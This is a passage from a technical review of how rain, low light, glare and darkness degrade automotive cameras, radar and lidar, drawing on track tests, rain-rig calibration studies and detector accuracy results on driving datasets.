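Radar's main weakness is its poor angular resolution, whatever the weather. Srivastav and Mandal give 4 degrees for an older short-range radar, 1 degree for a newer type that also measures height, and 0.1 degrees horizontally for a lidar with 32 beams. At 50 metres, these angles correspond to widths of 3.5 metres, 0.9 metres and 9 centimetres. The older radar could merge a person and the parked car beside them into a single object. Radar can measure speed to within about 0.1 m/s, so it separates the two more easily once the person starts walking. Radar cannot detect lane markings or the colour of a traffic light, so it can replace a blinded camera only for some tasks.

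### Three sensors under the same artificial rain

Li and colleagues compared a camera, a radar and a 16-beam lidar on one moving car. They used a track in Austria with a 100-metre-long rain plant, set to 25 mm/h for moderate rain and 100 mm/h for heavy rain. They drove 276 test cases in which other vehicles cut in, braked or pulled away, and compared each sensor's estimate of those vehicles' sideways position with a reference system. The table gives the width of the range containing the middle half of the errors.

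| Condition | Camera | Radar | Lidar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day, dry | 15 cm | 33 cm | 22 cm |
| Day, moderate rain | 20 cm | 35 cm | 25 cm |
| Day, heavy rain | 24 cm | 36 cm | 38 cm |
| Night, dry | 14 cm | 32 cm | 17 cm |
| Night, moderate rain | 17 cm | 33 cm | 25 cm |

Heavy rain increased the lidar's errors by about 70%, the camera's by about 55% and the radar's by only 7%. The radar was still less accurate than the camera in every condition, which is consistent with its coarse resolution.

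Moderate rain widened the camera's errors by about 5 centimetres by day and 3 at night, so rain was no more harmful at night in this test. But the track had good artificial lighting, so the result doesn't apply to dark roads. The wipers were also on, which removed much of the harm from drops on the windscreen. The camera still made more extreme errors at night, with 217 outliers on a dry road compared with 140 by day, and 265 at night in moderate rain.

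In another experiment, Weihmayr and colleagues placed a pedestrian dummy at distances of 3 to 44 metres in an indoor rain hall. At 98 mm/h, the radar recorded more points than expected from the dummy at distances up to 15 metres. The rain had evidently affected the count, so a tester who measured detection by the number of points could wrongly conclude that heavy rain makes pedestrians easier to detect.

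Artificial rain is often lighter than its nominal setting. In *From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall*, Xia, Zhao and colleagues (2026) cite calibration measurements from the outdoor rain field at CARISSMA, a German test centre, where settings of 10, 25 and 50 mm/h produced average rates of about 8.7, 17.4 and 31.2 mm/h. In their own 2.4 by 7.2 metre rain field, the same setting produced the equivalent of 11.5 mm/h along one path and 8.3 mm/h along another.

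Such differences may explain why lidar studies under artificial rain disagree. In one of the studies that Xia and colleagues compare, the number of points on the target fell steadily as rain increased. In another, it fell and then partly recovered at 120 mm/h, apparently because the operators had changed the nozzles, which changed the drops. In a third, it hardly depended on the rain.

The length of the rain field also affects how much laser light is lost. *REHEARSE-3D* (2025) provides camera, lidar and radar recordings from CARISSMA, where the sprinklers could cover up to 112 metres at 10 mm/h, but only 56 metres at 25 mm/h and 28 metres at 50 mm/h. For a target at the far end of each field, the relation from Kilic and colleagues predicts that 72%, 75% and 80% of the laser light remains after passing through the rain in both directions. The heaviest rain would therefore cause the smallest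 loss, because its field is the shortest. Comparing targets at the same distance inside the rain removes the effect of field length.

### Photon noise and motion blur

Lidar and radar supply their own light or radio waves, so darkness does them little harm. A camera depends on whatever light reaches it, and that light arrives as individual photons at random moments. If a pixel collects $N$ photons on average, the count varies by about $\sqrt{N}$ from one exposure to the next. The signal-to-noise ratio is therefore

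$$\frac{N}{\sqrt{N}} = \sqrt{N}.$$

A camera pixel that collects 10,000 photons has a signal-to-noise ratio of 100. With a hundredth of the light, it collects 100 photons and the ratio falls to 10. Daylight falls by slightly more than a factor of 100 during dusk. In even dimmer light the ratio falls faster, because the camera's electronics also add noise. If that noise is equivalent to 5 photons, the ratio is 8.9 for a pixel that collects 100 photons and 0.2 for one that collects a single photon.

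Photon noise can make rain more harmful at dusk. Take an object that is 10% darker than its background and covers 25 pixels. At 10,000 photons per pixel, the difference is 1,000 photons and the noise is about 100, a ratio of 10. Averaging over the 25 pixels reduces the noise fivefold and raises the ratio to 50. At dusk, with a hundredth of the light, the ratio is 5. Rain of 50 mm/h removes 22% of the contrast at 60 metres, which lowers the ratios to 39 in bright light and 3.9 at dusk. If the software needs a ratio of at least 4 to avoid false alarms, it fails to detect the object only at dusk in the rain.

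In low light, a camera may detect a nearby pedestrian but miss one further away. An object twice as far away covers a quarter as many pixels, so averaging across them reduces noise only half as much.

A longer exposure collects more photons but blurs anything that moves. A car at 15 m/s travels 0.45 metres during a 30 ms exposure, so a vehicle crossing ahead at that speed is smeared across 0.45 metres of the scene. The car's own motion mostly blurs objects near the side of the road. If the camera has 30 pixels per degree, a sign 3 metres to the side smears by about 3 pixels when it is 30 metres ahead and about 23 pixels at 10 metres. An object far ahead in the car's own lane hardly blurs.

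A camera that takes 30 pictures a second also cannot expose any of them for longer than 33 ms. If a picture is still too dark, the camera can only amplify the signal, which amplifies the photon noise equally.

### Dynamic range, glare and automatic exposure

Dynamic range is the ratio between the brightest and darkest parts of a scene that a camera can record in one picture. A camera with a range of 1,000 to 1 cannot capture both the evening sky and a dark car on the road if the sky is 5,000 times as bright as the car. An exposure short enough for the sky leaves the car hidden by noise, while one long enough for the car turns the sky, and anything nearly as bright, white. Some cameras combine short and long exposures to cover a much wider range. Zhang and colleagues note that this largely solves the problem of entering and leaving tunnels and helps when driving into direct sunlight. But if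 the camera takes the exposures one after another, a moving object can appear in two places in the combined picture.

Glare reduces contrast even in parts of the picture that are not white. Some of the light from a low sun scatters inside the lens and off dirt or drops on the glass, spreading a veil of brightness over the picture. If an object is 20% darker than its background and the veil is three times as bright as the background, the difference shrinks to 5% of the total brightness. On a wet road, light from a low sun reaches the camera both directly and by reflection.

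Zhang and colleagues show results for a lamp that produced 200,000 lx, about twice the light of a midday sun, and report that light this strong can cut a camera's visibility almost to zero. The lamp also left a large blank area around itself in the lidar data. Researchers at THI, the technical university in Ingolstadt that runs CARISSMA, study low sun, along with rain, fog and snow, because these conditions affect sensors. Glare doesn't always lead to dangerous driving. In tests by Beck and colleagues, Openpilot braked earlier when a low sun was straight ahead.

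Automatic exposure lags behind changes in light because the camera sets each exposure from the brightness of earlier pictures. A camera that can at most halve its exposure from one picture to the next needs seven pictures to adapt to light that suddenly becomes a hundred times brighter. At 30 pictures a second, that takes 0.23 seconds, in which a car at 15 m/s travels 3.5 metres. Such a lag can occur when the sun appears between two buildings or an oncoming car rounds a bend with its headlamps on, but nightfall is far too slow to cause it.

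In the *ANTI-CARLA* experiments, the sun never went below the horizon. Under a clear sky, a real camera would still have had a few hundred lux of light. Glare and limited dynamic range are therefore more likely than photon noise to explain failures in these tests, as far as CARLA reproduces any of these effects.

### Whether dusk is harder than night

Photon noise affects cameras more at night than at dusk because there is less light, but contrast can make dusk harder. The sky is still bright while the ground is already dark, so automatic exposure that takes the sky into account underexposes the road. Many drivers have not yet switched on their headlamps, and a dark car is harder to detect with its headlamps off.

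Headlamps can also reduce contrast at dusk. Imagine a pedestrian whose dark clothes reflect 10% of the light, standing well in front of a wall that reflects 20%. Under skylight alone, the pedestrian is half as bright as the wall. The car's headlamps shine mostly on the pedestrian, who is nearer. Once they add as much light as the sky provides, the pedestrian and the wall are equally bright, and the contrast between them vanishes. A headlamp beam of 10,000 candela gives

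$$\frac{10{,}000}{50^2} = 4 \text{ lx}$$

at 50 metres, and skylight falls to about that level near the end of civil twilight. As the sky darkens further, the pedestrian becomes brighter than the wall and stands out again. Real clothes and walls vary in colour and texture, so a pedestrian is unlikely to disappear completely, but contrast could well be lower for part of dusk than later at night.

None of the measurements above tests this. Li and colleagues did their night runs under good lighting and did no runs at dusk. A suitable experiment would use a fixed camera to record raw images of a pedestrian dummy of known reflectivity, every 2 degrees as the sun goes from 10 degrees above the horizon to 12 degrees below it. At each step, the testers would place the dummy at several distances, photograph it with the headlamps off and on, and measure the brightness of the dummy and its background.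 They would repeat the series facing towards and away from the sunset, on dry and wet roads.

The key measurement is the greatest distance at which the dummy stands out from the noise by a fixed ratio. If dusk is harder than night, this distance will reach a minimum while the sun is between 0 and 6 degrees below the horizon, then increase. Night is harder if the distance keeps falling until the sky is fully dark. Comparing images taken with and without headlamps would show whether the lamps cause any minimum.

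### Stopping on a wet road at dusk

A shorter detection distance is dangerous only if the car then can't stop in time. At speed $v$, with a delay $t$ before the brakes act and a deceleration $a$, the car needs

$$d = vt + \frac{v^2}{2a}.$$

Suppose an autonomous car detects a stationary car from 60 metres by day but only 40 metres in low light. At 15 m/s (54 km/h), with a delay of 1 second before braking, it needs about 34 metres to stop if it brakes at 6 m/s² on a dry road, and 43 metres if it manages only 4 m/s² on a wet one. In low light, it could therefore stop in time on the dry road but not on the wet one.

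| Condition | Detection distance | Stopping distance | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry day | 60 m | 34 m | Stops with 26 m to spare |
| Wet day | 60 m | 43 m | Stops with 17 m to spare |
| Dry dusk | 40 m | 34 m | Stops with 6 m to spare |
| Wet dusk | 40 m | 43 m | Hits the car at about 5 m/s |

In this example, the car crashes only at dusk on a wet road, even though the rain doesn't shorten the detection distance. Low light removes most of the stopping margin, and the wet road removes the rest. A tester who recorded only crashes would find a strong interaction between rain and dusk, while one who recorded the remaining distance would find that the two effects add. If rain also worsens the camera's view, the crash is more severe.

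In CARLA, rain does not reduce the default tyre grip, so the simulated car would stop within 34 metres and pass the test in wet dusk. For the same reason, failures that do appear in CARLA's simulated rain probably understate the danger on a real road.

Delay matters as much as detection distance. When images are noisy, the software can need more of them to confirm a detection. If this adds half a second in wet conditions at dusk, the car hits the obstacle at about 9 m/s instead of 5. Goodin and colleagues calculated that the heaviest rain they simulated, 45 mm/h, would lower the safe speed for their lidar system only from about 14 to 12 m/s. Those speeds correspond to braking at about 4.5 m/s² with no delay. With a 1-second delay, the same detection distances would allow only about 10 and 8 m/s.

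A system that recognised the conditions could also avoid this crash by slowing down slightly. In wet dusk, a car travelling at 14.3 m/s instead of 15 would stop just within the 40 metres. That is a reduction of less than 3 km/h. A reduction of about 6 km/h would leave 4 metres to spare.

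## Tests of whole vehicles in artificial rain and darkness

On a test track, engineers can put a complete car through the same manoeuvre in wet and dry conditions and see whether it crashes. Most of the tests below used driver assistance systems in production cars.

### Water on the windscreen

The American Automobile Association (AAA) tested four 2020 crossovers for *Effect of Environmental Factors on ADAS Sensor Performance* (2021). A nozzle sprayed each car's windscreen with one litre of water a minute while the wipers ran at medium speed. The road stayed dry, the spray did not target the radar, and all the runs took place in daylight without a low sun. The tests therefore measured little besides the effect of water on the glass in front of the camera.

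AAA gives the flow of water but no rainfall rate. If all the water landed on a windscreen of 1.3 square metres, the glass received about 46 mm/h. A moving windscreen catches more rain than a stationary one, so at 35 mph the spray would correspond to natural rain of about 21 mm/h, assuming that drops fall at 6 m/s and the glass is 30 degrees from horizontal. That rate is well inside the heavy-rain class of PAS 1883, though AAA calls its conditions moderate.

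In the lane-keeping test, each car made four dry runs and four wet runs at 45 mph while the driver held the wheel only lightly. The cars crossed a lane marking in 11 of the 16 wet runs (69%). AAA gives no matching figure for the dry runs, but it describes the runs in which a car left the lane before the end. There were six such runs in the wet, four by the Volkswagen Tiguan and two by the Toyota RAV4, and one in the dry, also by the RAV4. The Buick Enclave weaved more in the wet, and the Hyundai Santa Fe drove much the same in both.

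In the braking test, the cars approached a stationary dummy car at 25 or 35 mph, and the driver did not brake. AAA left the Tiguan out of these results because its automatic braking turned out to use only radar.

| Car | 25 mph, dry | 25 mph, wet | 35 mph, dry | 35 mph, wet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buick Enclave | 0 of 4 runs hit the target | 0 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Hyundai Santa Fe | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
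| Toyota RAV4 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 | 0 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| All three | 0 of 12 | 2 of 10 | 2 of 12 | 4 of 12 |

AAA reports collision rates in artificial rain of 17% at 25 mph and 33% at 35 mph. The 17% figure matches 2 collisions in 12 planned runs, but to protect the car, the testers stopped after the RAV4 had crashed twice. They drove only 10 runs, so the collision rate was 20%.

These percentages mostly reflect the results of one car, the RAV4, which hit the target in five of six wet runs and none of eight dry ones. If the water made no difference, a split like this would arise by chance about three times in a thousand. The other two cars together had one collision in 16 wet runs and two in 16 dry runs. The study is therefore good evidence that water on the windscreen can disable a braking system, but three cars are far too few to estimate how many models have this weakness.

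The RAV4's failures came after it had detected the target. At 35 mph, it issued its warning about 39 metres away in both wet and dry runs. In its worst crash, at an impact speed of 22 mph, the brakes came on at the usual distance but slowed the car at an average of only about 3 m/s², compared with about 5 m/s² in dry runs. The road was dry even in the wet runs, so poor grip cannot explain the difference. In one run at 25 mph, the brakes came on 7 metres from the target instead of about 18. AAA does not identify the cause, but the water may have interrupted the camera's view often enough for the software to delay or reduce braking.

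The RAV4 also stopped with almost no margin. At 35 mph with a dry windscreen, it stopped 10 to 23 centimetres from the target, while the Santa Fe always stopped at least a metre away. A small loss of braking was therefore enough to make the RAV4 hit the target, and two of its three wet collisions at that test speed had impact speeds of 4 mph or less.

AAA repeated both tests with a pattern of dirt and insect remains stamped on the glass in front of the camera. None of the 24 braking runs ended in a collision, and lane keeping changed little. The dirt and insects, which covered a small part of the camera's view, evidently did less harm than a constantly changing layer of water, at least in the amount AAA used.

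### Wet roads, glare and snow

The US Federal Highway Administration (FHWA) sponsored two rounds of tests at a proving ground in Ohio, in July 2020 and early 2021. *Automated Vehicles and Adverse Weather Phase 3*, by Boyapati, Eddy and Seitz, describes both. The summer round used two production cars with driver assistance, one with a single forward camera and one with several cameras. FHWA's summary, *Automated Vehicles and Adverse Weather*, reports that they drove through four road layouts at 45 mph, at least seven times each. A run ended early if the steering system switched off or the car strayed more than a foot from its lane for two seconds.

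| Layout | Car with one camera | Car with several cameras |
|---|---|---|
| Barrels that require a lane change | Did not detect them, even on a dry road | Mixed results by day, difficulty on a wet road at night |
| Closing lane with markings | Worse on a wet road at night | Changed lane smoothly in all conditions |
| Misleading brake marks | Kept its lane | Kept its lane |
| Lane line that disappears | Trouble detecting markings on a wet road at night | Drove smoothly in all conditions |

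Crosswinds of 40 mph, tested only with the barrels, made no visible difference. Boyapati and colleagues conclude that no single condition was consistently the hardest, and that even the same car's results varied considerably from run to run. The first car's results with the barrels can't be used to judge the effect of weather, because it never detected them even in good conditions.

The difficulties at night are more informative, but the test design leaves their cause uncertain. The cars drove on a dry road by day without glare, on a wet road by day with sun glare, and on a wet road at night with glare. Some problems appeared only at night, so a wet road alone probably did not cause them. But the cars did not drive on a dry road at night, so the tests can't show whether darkness alone would have caused these problems or whether they required both darkness and a wet, reflective road.

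The winter round compared a production car that relied on cameras with a Level 3 prototype that used lidar and a detailed map. The prototype performed better in snow and ice. Snow hides the lane markings that a camera-based system needs, but the prototype could find its position by matching lidar readings to the map. When that matching failed, the prototype miscalculated its position and left its planned path. The two vehicles also had different software, and the prototype followed a path programmed in advance, so lidar may explain only part of the difference in performance.

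In an earlier round of FHWA tests with five vehicles, systems with radar and cameras still had trouble in rain and ice, but less consistently than a system with cameras alone, according to USDOT's *Field Test of Automated Vehicles in Adverse Weather* (2022).

### Pedestrian braking at night

In 2019, AAA tested the automatic pedestrian braking of four cars. In 40% of daylight runs at 20 mph, the cars avoided hitting an adult dummy crossing the road. At night, the systems were ineffective. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, began rating vehicles on pedestrian braking in the dark in 2022, and only four of the first 23 earned its top rating. An IIHS study of real crashes, published the same year, linked pedestrian braking to 27% fewer pedestrian crashes overall but found no difference on unlit roads in the dark.

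In April 2024, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) issued a rule requiring automatic braking on nearly all new cars and light trucks from September 2029. The carmakers' main US trade association challenged the rule in court in January 2025. As issued, the rule requires the system to brake for pedestrians in darkness as well as daylight, and the night tests cover both low-beam and high-beam headlamps. The test procedure calls for a dry road and no rain, so a car could pass the night tests and still brake badly for a pedestrian on a wet night.

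### How far the results apply to robotaxis

None of these tests put a commercial robotaxi in artificial rain. The closest was FHWA's winter prototype, which ran open-source software with sensors added after manufacture. Its summer tests wetted the road without simulating falling rain. The collision rates from AAA and IIHS therefore can't be used as estimates for an ADS.

Some of the mechanisms should still carry over to robotaxis, whose cameras and lidar also sit behind covers that get wet. A second type of sensor is not enough by itself. The RAV4 had a forward radar, which AAA's spray did not target, and still hit the dummy car. The benefit depends on whether the software will brake hard when radar or lidar detects an object that the camera doesn't confirm. A system that does this too readily brakes for objects that aren't there, which is one reason driver assistance systems often wait for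 confirmation. An ADS has no driver to fall back on, so its designers have to balance false braking against missed objects differently.

### How test sites make rain

PRISSMA, a French research project, lists seven facilities around the world for testing in controlled bad weather. Most rain rigs pump water through overhead nozzles, and operators set the intensity by changing the flow or the combination of nozzles. This rain can differ from natural rain in its amount, its evenness, and the size and speed of its drops.

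At PAVIN, an indoor fog and rain platform in France, rainfall settings of 17, 50, 101 and 175 mm/h produced about 19, 39, 83 and 139 mm/h, according to calibration results cited by Xia and colleagues. The platform slightly overshot at the lowest setting and fell short by about a fifth at the others. Rain also tends to be heaviest directly below the nozzles, so a single gauge may not represent the rest of the field.

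Natural raindrops fall long enough to reach a steady speed, which is higher for larger drops. A drop 3 millimetres wide settles at about 8 m/s, but one that starts from rest at a nozzle 4 metres up reaches the ground at only about 6.7 m/s. Nozzles can also break the water into a fine spray. Xia and colleagues found an excess of small, slow drops in their own rig.

Like the small drops in tyre spray, these block more light than the same amount of ordinary rain, and their low speed adds to the effect because they spend longer in the air. If all the drops have diameter $d$ and fall at speed $u$, rainfall $r$ blocks light in proportion to

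$$\frac{r}{u\,d}.$$

Artificial rain of 10 mm/h whose drops are half as wide and fall half as fast as natural ones therefore blocks as much light as natural rain of 40 mm/h. A vehicle that fails in such a rig might perform well in natural rain of the same nominal intensity.

The size of the rain area also limits these tests. ROADVIEW, a European research project, notes that PAVIN can produce heavier rain than CARISSMA, but over shorter distances. The outdoor Digitrans site wets 600 square metres, according to *The Rain Test Domain* (2025). If that area were a strip 6 metres wide, it would be 100 metres long, and a car at 35 mph would drive through it in just over six seconds. The car could make an emergency stop in that time, but water would not build up on its sensors as it would over several minutes of driving.

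Ordinary rain rigs do not reproduce the spray from the tyres of a vehicle ahead. To simulate it, AstaZero (2024), a Swedish proving ground, built a trailer with a water tank and high-pressure nozzles. A vehicle can tow the trailer in front of the sensors. The trailer's spray reduces visibility by up to 80%, with a repeatability of 5% to 15%. Wind and changing light were among the main difficulties.

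### Equivalent rainfall

Xia and colleagues estimate which natural rain a rig's artificial rain best represents, and use that estimate in place of the rig's nominal setting. They calculate it separately for each path through the artificial rain, because a car or a sensor's line of sight passes through only part of the rain.

1. They measured the rain at 45 points, in five lengthwise rows of nine. At each point, an optical instrument recorded the rainfall and counted the drops in 32 classes of size and 32 of speed.
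2. They compared each point with natural rain of nearly the same intensity, drawn from more than 10,000 one-minute samples collected over a year in Zhengzhou, China.
3. They gave each point a realism score, which is higher when the mix of drop sizes and speeds resembles natural rain. Combinations that don't occur in the natural samples lower the score.
4. They averaged the rainfall along each path, giving realistic points more weight.

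If point $i$ has rainfall $r_i$ and realism $w_i$, the equivalent rainfall is

$$r_{\text{eq}} = \frac{\sum_i w_i r_i}{\sum_i w_i}.$$

If three points have rainfall of 8, 10 and 18 mm/h and realism scores of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.1, the simple average of the rainfall is 12 mm/h. The equivalent rainfall is about 9.7 mm/h because the wettest point, where the drops are least like natural rain, gets the least weight.

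The method also attaches an uncertainty to the result. It starts from the variation in rainfall along the path:

$$\Delta = k_1 k_2 \sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2}{n_{\text{eff}}}}.$$

Here $\sigma^2$ is the weighted variance of the rainfall, and $n_{\text{eff}}$ is the effective number of points, which falls when a few points have most of the weight. The factor $k_1$ exceeds 1 if the drops are not realistic enough. The factor $k_2$ exceeds 1 if a lidar aimed at a dummy 20 metres away records a point count or reflectivity outside the range seen in natural rain. That range comes from 728 recordings with the same model of lidar and the same kind of dummy.

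The table gives the results for one setting of the rig, which the operators call "drizzle". Path VI lies between paths IV and V.

| Path | Simple average, mm/h | Equivalent rainfall, mm/h | Realism score |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 11.0 | 8.4 ± 1.0 | 0.49 |
| II | 15.8 | 13.2 ± 1.8 | 0.23 |
| III | 15.2 | 13.0 ± 1.6 | 0.25 |
| IV | 11.3 | 11.5 ± 0.3 | 0.43 |
| V | 6.4 | 5.5 ± 0.9 | 0.69 |
| VI | 8.9 | 8.3 ± 0.3 | 0.46 |

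This "drizzle" was moderate rain on path V and heavy rain on the other five paths, according to the classes in PAS 1883. Path IV had twice the equivalent rainfall of path V, though they are about half a metre apart. A test car that drifted slightly to one side could therefore have been driving in a different intensity of rain.

The wettest paths, II and III, ran near the centre of the spray and had drops least like those in natural rain. Path V had the most realistic drops, but the lidar recorded more points on the dummy there than it would in natural rain. Xia and colleagues prefer paths IV and VI, where the rainfall was steady, the drops were moderately realistic and the lidar readings were closer to the natural range. The same two paths scored best on a conventional measure of evenness, so the new method changed the estimated rainfall and its uncertainty more than the choice of path.

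Rainfall on path VI may look more even than it is, because its values are interpolated from paths IV and V, and averaging two uneven paths tends to smooth out the variation in each. The uncertainty figures depend on how strongly the method penalises unrealistic drops and unusual lidar readings, so they aren't ordinary confidence intervals. Xia and colleagues acknowledge that the lidar readings can't serve as an independent check on the uncertainty, because those readings help to set it.

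The greatest limitation for tests in heavy rain is that the natural samples stop at 20 mm/h. Jtown, a Japanese test site, advertises rain of 30, 50 and 80 mm/h, and CARISSMA can reach about 104 mm/h. The method can't yet give an equivalent value for artificial rain that heavy, because there are no natural samples to compare it with. Extending the method would require recording cloudbursts, which are rare and short, and repeating the measurements at other rigs.

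### Low sun with rain

Jtown has equipment for rain, fog, sunlight and street lighting, so a tester there can in principle combine a bright lamp with artificial rain. But a lamp reproduces the setting sun poorly. Sunlight arrives in almost parallel rays and keeps the same direction and brightness as a car drives forward, while the glare from a lamp a few tens of metres away grows brighter and shifts across the camera's view.

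An outdoor rig can use the real low sun only briefly. In London at an equinox, the sun takes about 40 minutes to sink from 6 degrees above the horizon to sunset. That leaves time for eight five-minute runs in an evening, each with the sun at a different height. The track also has to point towards the sunset, and wind can blow the artificial rain off course. AAA avoided these problems by not testing near sunrise or sunset, which makes its comparison of wet and dry runs cleaner but leaves out the condition in which *ANTI-CARLA* reported most of its failures.

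Testers can instead wait for natural weather. At Cardington in England, the Met Office and the National Physical Laboratory have measured sensors in rain, hail, sunshine and fog for about two years, according to the Met Office's *How do autonomous vehicles react to the weather?*. They found a relationship between weather and sensor performance but say it needs further study, including of different road surfaces and vehicle movements. Natural rain has the drops and light that vehicles meet on the road, but testers have to wait for heavy rain to coincide with a low sun, and they can't repeat the same evening without the rain.

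## Detection accuracy on recorded driving in rain, at dusk and at night

Recorded driving contains natural rain and real sunsets, which are hard to reproduce at test sites. Researchers sort the recordings by condition, run the same detector on each group and compare how well it finds the labelled objects. But the groups also differ in their streets and traffic, so a detector may score lower at night partly because the night images contain different objects.

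Detectors are usually scored by average precision (AP). Precision is the fraction of a detector's detections that are correct, and recall is the fraction of real objects that it finds. AP is precision averaged over all levels of recall, which the tester varies by lowering the confidence required to report an object. The mean of AP over classes such as cars and pedestrians is called mAP and is given here as a percentage.

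Datasets define a correct detection differently, so their scores can't be compared directly. For camera images, the overlap between the detector's box and the labelled box usually has to be at least half of the total area the two boxes cover. The nuScenes dataset instead uses the distance between the centres of the two boxes and averages the results for limits of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 metres (*CoreNet*, 2025).

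### How much rain and dusk the datasets contain

BDD100K is a collection of 100,000 driving videos, with one labelled image from each. Its creators tagged each image with the weather and one of three times of day. *Detector Operating Behavior Inference via Data-Space Sampling* (Becker, Weiss and Hübner, 2026) gives counts for the two parts of the dataset with public labels, and the table combines them.

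| Weather | Day | Dawn or dusk | Night |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 14,218 | 2,311 | 26,158 |
| Rain | 2,918 | 383 | 2,494 |
| All weather | 41,986 | 5,805 | 31,900 |

Only 0.5% of the images in the BDD100K dataset show rain at dawn or dusk. The tags are also coarse, with no rainfall rate or sun altitude. *BDD100K* (2018) reports that a network trained to predict the weather and scene tags was right only about 50% to 60% of the time on average. Many images probably fall between categories.

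The nuScenes dataset has 1,000 scenes recorded with six cameras and a lidar. *Rain rendering for evaluating and improving robustness to bad weather* (2020) checked the nuScenes weather labels against a historical database and kept 24,134 dry and 6,028 rainy images from the front camera. The rainy images are dark and have blurred drops on the lens, but they show no falling rain. ACDC, a dataset of adverse conditions, has 1,000 images each of fog, rain and snow and 1,006 of night, according to *SUSTechGAN* (2024). That paper also introduces AllRain, which has 2,121 rainy images from online videos, none of them taken at night. Of BDD100K, nuScenes and ACDC, only BDD100K has a category for dusk.

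### Camera detectors in rain and at night

In *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026) trained five camera detectors on clear daytime images from BDD100K and tested them on ACDC. Compared with clear days in BDD100K, mAP fell by 19% to 35% in rain and by 50% to 63% at night, but hardly changed in fog.

The night figure depends heavily on rare vehicle types. Each class has equal weight in mAP, but the night images contained only 57 buses and 22 trucks. For YOLO11m, one of the five detectors, mAP fell by 54% at night and 24% in rain. With only cars and pedestrians included, it fell by 27% at night and 14% in rain.

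The comparison also mixes the effect of weather with the effect of changing datasets. Fog is unlikely to be harmless, so the ACDC images were probably easier in some other way, perhaps because the labelled objects were closer. If so, the results for rain and night understate how much those conditions reduce accuracy. Mahin and colleagues do not explain why they list 1,661 rainy images when *SUSTechGAN* gives 1,000 for ACDC.

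*Enabling Federated Object Detection for Connected Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) tested detectors trained on daytime images by day and at night. The loss of accuracy at night varied considerably between detectors. The mAP of Deformable DETR fell from 63.9% by day to 43.0% at night, while that of YOLOv11 fell from 59.2% to 49.8%.

### Dusk apart from night

None of these studies gives an average precision for dusk. The closest result is an exploratory analysis by Becker and colleagues, who used a small detector trained on general photographs to detect vehicles in BDD100K. For each condition, they measured how the detector's hits and false alarms changed with its confidence threshold, then calculated the distance between these curves and those for clear days. Two samples of the same condition were up to 0.44 apart, so distances up to that size could be noise.

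| Condition | Distance from clear day, all vehicles | Distance, vehicles at least 64 pixels tall |
|---|---|---|
| Rainy day | 0.50 | 0.93 |
| Dawn or dusk | 0.43 | 1.00 |
| Clear night | 1.88 | 1.91 |
| Rainy night | 2.36 | 2.11 |
| Noise level | 0.44 | 0.82 |

Across all vehicles, the detector behaved at dusk much as it did by day. For vehicles that looked large, mostly the nearest ones, the difference between dusk and day was slightly above the noise level. That difference does not show that the detector did worse at dusk.

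This is some evidence that dusk is no harder than night, at least for detecting vehicles. It is weak evidence about wet dusk, because the dusk group includes all kinds of weather and only about 7% of its images show rain. It also doesn't test whether headlamps and fading skylight make pedestrians harder to see at dusk.

A researcher could run a direct test by taking a detector trained on other data and comparing its recall for pedestrians in BDD100K images from dry days, wet days, dry dusk and wet dusk. City images in BDD100K contain about one person each at night and three by day. At those rates, the 383 images of wet dawn or dusk would give a 95% interval of about ±3 to ±5 percentage points for recall at wet dawn or dusk, if each person is treated as independent. A detector trained on BDD100K could be tested only on the 55 such images in the validation set, which would widen the interval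 to between ±8 and ±13 points.

### Lidar and fused systems

*Revisiting Radar Camera Alignment by Contrastive Learning for 3D Object Detection* (2025) reports mean average precision (mAP) by condition on the nuScenes dataset for the lidar detector CenterPoint and several systems that combine cameras and radar, including RCAlign, which the paper introduces.

| System | Sunny | Rainy | Day | Night |
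|---|---|---|---|---|
| CenterPoint (lidar) | 62.9% | 59.2% | 62.8% | 35.4% |
| CRN (camera and radar) | 54.8% | 57.0% | 55.1% | 30.4% |
| RCAlign (camera and radar) | 56.7% | 61.0% | 57.5% | 35.7% |

The lidar detector's score fell by 44% at night, even though lidar supplies its own light. Most of that fall must have a cause other than darkness, such as different objects on the road at night, too few examples of rare classes or too few night scans in training. The scores of CRN and RCAlign, which use cameras, fell by 45% and 38%, little or no more than the lidar detector's. Their low night scores on nuScenes are therefore weak evidence that darkness hid objects from the cameras.

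In rain, the lidar detector scored 6% lower than in sunshine, while CRN scored 4% higher and RCAlign 8% higher. Rain doesn't make camera images clearer, so the rainy scenes probably contained objects that were easier for these systems to detect. The paper attributes RCAlign's lead over the lidar detector in rain and at night to radar. But RCAlign leads by only 0.3 points at night, and CRN, which also uses radar, scores lower than the lidar detector in both conditions.

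Adding a camera can reduce detection accuracy in bad weather. Park, Jeong and Yoon (2026), in *RAF*, used K-Radar, a dataset of camera, lidar and radar recordings. They sorted its 58 sequences by how much of the camera image the weather obscured: none in 21, part in 28 and all in 9. When they simply added a camera to existing lidar-radar systems, accuracy improved in normal weather but improved little or fell in bad weather.

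Their solution was a network that estimates a reliability $R$, from 0 to 1, for each part of the image. The system multiplies the image features there by

$$0.2 + 0.8R,$$

so a part that the network considers useless keeps only a fifth of its weight. With this change, adding the camera raised average precision by up to 7.4 percentage points. On K-Radar, the evaluation covered only sedans, so it doesn't show whether the method helps with pedestrians.

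*SARFusion* (2026) makes separate camera, lidar and combined predictions so it can adapt to whichever sensor is more reliable in a scene. Its tests include strong sunlight as a separate condition, along with rain, snow and fog. In *Evaluating the Impact of Weather-Induced Sensor Occlusion on BEVFusion* (2025), BEVFusion, which also combines camera and lidar, coped well with a partly covered camera as long as its lidar was clear, but heavy rain may wet both sensors at once.

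### Synthetic rain on real images

Dataset tags can't show how accuracy changes with rainfall, and weather stations usually report only hourly averages. Halder, Lalonde and de Charette (2019), in *Physics-Based Rendering for Improving Robustness to Rain*, dealt with this by adding rain of a chosen intensity to clear photographs:

1. They estimated the distance to every part of the scene.
2. They simulated falling drops for the chosen rainfall, taking account of the camera's motion and exposure time.
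3. They drew the larger drops as streaks, lit according to the surroundings.
4. They treated drops smaller than a pixel as a thin fog that removes contrast with distance.

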